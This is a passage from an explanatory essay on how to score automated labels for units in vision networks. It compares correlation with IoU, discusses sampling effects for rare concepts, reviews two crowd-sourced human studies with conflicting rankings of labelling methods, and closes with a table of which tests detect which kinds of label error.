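| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Suppose a label fits exactly the 50 images, out of 50,000, that activate a unit. Broadening the label to fit 100 images adds 50 wrong ones, but the label and the unit still agree on the other 49,950, so accuracy barely changes. IoU falls by half because it ignores images that neither fit the label nor activate the unit. If the concept were present in 10% of the images, the same doubling would lower accuracy to 0.9, a noticeable drop. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to be active on few inputs, so a score that works only for common concepts is of little use for them.

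Rarity also explains why sampling only top and random images weakens correlation. Researchers use such samples to save money. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, 25 images came from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 were random. For an ideal unit, an overly general label can lose points only if at least one wrongly added image turns up in the random half. If a fraction $\gamma$ of all images fit the correct label, doubling it wrongly adds another fraction $\gamma$, and the chance of drawing at least one of these is

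$$1 - (1-\gamma)^{25}$$

This simple formula almost exactly reproduces the detection rates in their simulations.

| Share of images that fit the correct label | Chance according to the formula | Detection rate in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For a concept in 0.1% of images, a test would need about 3,000 random images to have a 95% chance of including even one mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues think this kind of sampling also explains why a 2023 study of language models by Huang and colleagues found low F1-scores for descriptions that had very high correlations on top and random samples. They note that oversampling active images is harmless if the calculation corrects for it.

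### Two human studies with different winners

Bai and colleagues had crowd workers compare labels from their method, Describe-and-Dissect, with labels from three older methods. They used 800 units from four layers of ResNet-50 and 200 from four layers of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. For each unit, three workers looked at the ten images that activated it most, rated each of the four labels from 1 to 5 for how well it described most of the images, and then chose the best label.

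| Method | ResNet-50: rating | ResNet-50: chosen as best | ResNet-18: rating | ResNet-18: chosen as best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.89% | 4.14 | 54.67% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.11% | 3.52 | 19.39% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.29% | 3.14 | 13.32% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.71% | 3.33 | 12.62% |

These differences are large and held in both networks. Bai and colleagues also sensibly discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker's favourite label wasn't among the ones that worker had rated highest.

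Still, the set-up favours Describe-and-Dissect. Its procedure selected the ten images by average activation, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better. Describe-and-Dissect also writes its labels from its top-activating images, so the workers were largely checking whether the labels fit the images they were based on. The study is good evidence that people think these labels fit the strongest responses, but it can't show how often the labels are too general.

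In a later study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), since retitled *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues asked people about images from the whole activation range to estimate the correlation between labels and activations over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Workers saw 15 images at a time and ticked those that fitted the label. At $0.06 per set, having three people check every image would cost about $600 per label.

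A random sample would be cheaper but nearly useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images fit the label, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none of them. The researchers therefore used *importance sampling*, which draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight. They draw image $i$ with a probability

$$q_i \propto \left|\,\bar a_i\,\hat c_i + 0.001\,\right|$$

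where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\hat c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate of how well the image fits the label, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The product tends to be large when an image activates the unit strongly, fits the label well, or both. If the formula makes an image 100 times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample, the image counts for a hundredth as much in the calculation, so the result still estimates the correlation over all 50,000 images. In tests, this reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

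Worker mistakes are the other difficulty. On five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard", workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If they checked all 50,000 images for a concept present in 50, they would correctly tick about 44 images and wrongly tick about 6,500. To limit the damage, the researchers combined the answers using Bayes' rule. If two workers both tick an image, the probability that it fits is

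$$\frac{0.87^2\,\pi}{0.87^2\,\pi + 0.13^2\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the *prior*, the probability assumed before anyone looks. With a prior of 1% for every image, two ticks raise the probability to 31%. In another version, SigLIP supplies a separate prior for each image. This needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy, but it lets SigLIP overrule people. If SigLIP gives an image a probability of 0.1%, the lowest allowed, two ticks raise it only to 4%.

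Together, these savings reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. That paid for 1,000 labels, with two workers judging 90 images per label. Five methods each labeled 100 units in each of two networks. The table shows the average correlations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect used newer language models than in their original papers, and Linear Explanations could use only one concept per unit.

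| Method | ResNet-50, prior of 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Vision transformer, prior of 1% | Vision transformer, SigLIP prior | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
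| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, and Describe-and-Dissect had the lowest average. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. They think the methods based on language models vary more in quality from unit to unit and produce labels that are too specific because they concentrate on the strongest responses. If they are right, a study of top-activating images would not reveal that the labels are too specific.

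The two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest. On ResNet-50, with the same prior for every image, Describe-and-Dissect came second, slightly ahead of CLIP-Dissect. It did worst on the vision transformer, where each unit gives a single number instead of an activation map, so cropping presumably couldn't help. The later study also covered only late layers, while Bai and colleagues averaged over four layers.

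Linear Explanations' lead is also less secure than its five first places suggest. With the 1% prior, its margin over the runner-up was 0.021 on ResNet-50 and 0.028 on the vision transformer, each only slightly more than one standard error if the errors are independent. Margins were larger with the SigLIP prior, but this version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels. The study itself used SigLIP in selecting the methods and images and, for half of the results, in judging the answers. The columns with the 1% prior are the fairer test, although SigLIP still influenced which images people saw.

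Most of the methods also generated their labels from the validation images that the study used to test those labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by the same researchers, advises against this. With 50,000 images, the overlap probably has little effect.

One laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, produced both human studies and also CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and Linear Explanations, and one of its own methods won each study. *CoSy* has a similar overlap, since three of its six authors had worked on INVERT. I see no sign of manipulation, and the laboratory's own earlier method did poorly in the later San Diego study. The more likely problem is that people who build both a method and a test apply the same idea of a good label to both. INVERT maximises AUC, which is also what *CoSy* measures. Linear Explanations fits activations across the whole range, and the study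 it won measures how well labels do that. A comparison by a group with no method of its own would be more convincing.

### What the scores can still hide

A label can score well over all images despite a serious omission. The invented unit that responds strongly to skiing has 400 active images, 25 of which show skiing. Suppose its activation is 9 on the 10 strongest images, 5 on the next 90, 1 on the remaining 300 and 0 elsewhere. The label "skiing" misses 94% of the active images, yet its correlation with the activations is 0.47, because the strongest responses affect the correlation most. That is more than twice the average of the best method in the human study. A label that names only one trigger of a polysemantic unit can also score well, as "cat face" did earlier.

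When a trigger and its surroundings always appear together in the probe images, only generated or edited images can separate them. When the labelling tool causes the error, it matters whether the test uses the same tool. But if CLIP wrongly matches striped images to "zebra", SigLIP may well do the same and give the wrong label a good score. Controls with shuffled activations or untrained networks can't reveal a mistake that two models share.

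Newer tests can also miss errors. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives GPT-5.6-Terra, a model that accepts pictures, an explanation of a sparse-autoencoder feature and asks which of two images activates the feature more. The benchmark uses five pairs for each of 1,000 features, and the errors it can detect depend on the pairs. If a unit that responds to boats is labelled "canoe", a pair with a ferry and a kitchen would show that the label is too narrow, but a pair with a canoe and a kitchen would not. The benchmark also excludes features that respond more strongly to backgrounds. This removes units for which "water" or "sky" would be the right answer, so a method that always names the main object would not lose points for doing so.

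The table shows which of the three main tests reveal each of the five errors. Overly general and overly specific labels have separate rows because the tests give different results for them.

| Error | Rating top-activating images | Generated pictures, as in *CoSy* | Correlation over all probe images | What can remain undetected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too general | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Excess breadth that neither the probe images nor the generated pictures show |
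| Too specific | Catches it only if the top images are varied | Misses it | Catches it | Triggers that are absent from the probe images |
| Names the surroundings | Misses it if all the top images share them | Usually catches it | Catches it if they also appear without the trigger | Surroundings that always accompany the trigger |
| Names one of several triggers | Catches it only if the top images show another trigger | Misses it | Lowers the score, sometimes only slightly | A weak or rare trigger |
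| Describes only the strongest responses | Misses it | Misses it | Lowers the score, but less than the omission deserves | The content of weaker responses, unless recall is measured range by range |
| Comes from the labelling tool | Catches many unrelated words, but not a theme that fits the top images by chance | Catches most unrelated words | Catches it if the images suit the network and the judging model is independent | Mistakes shared by the labelling and judging models, and responses to images the network never normally receives |
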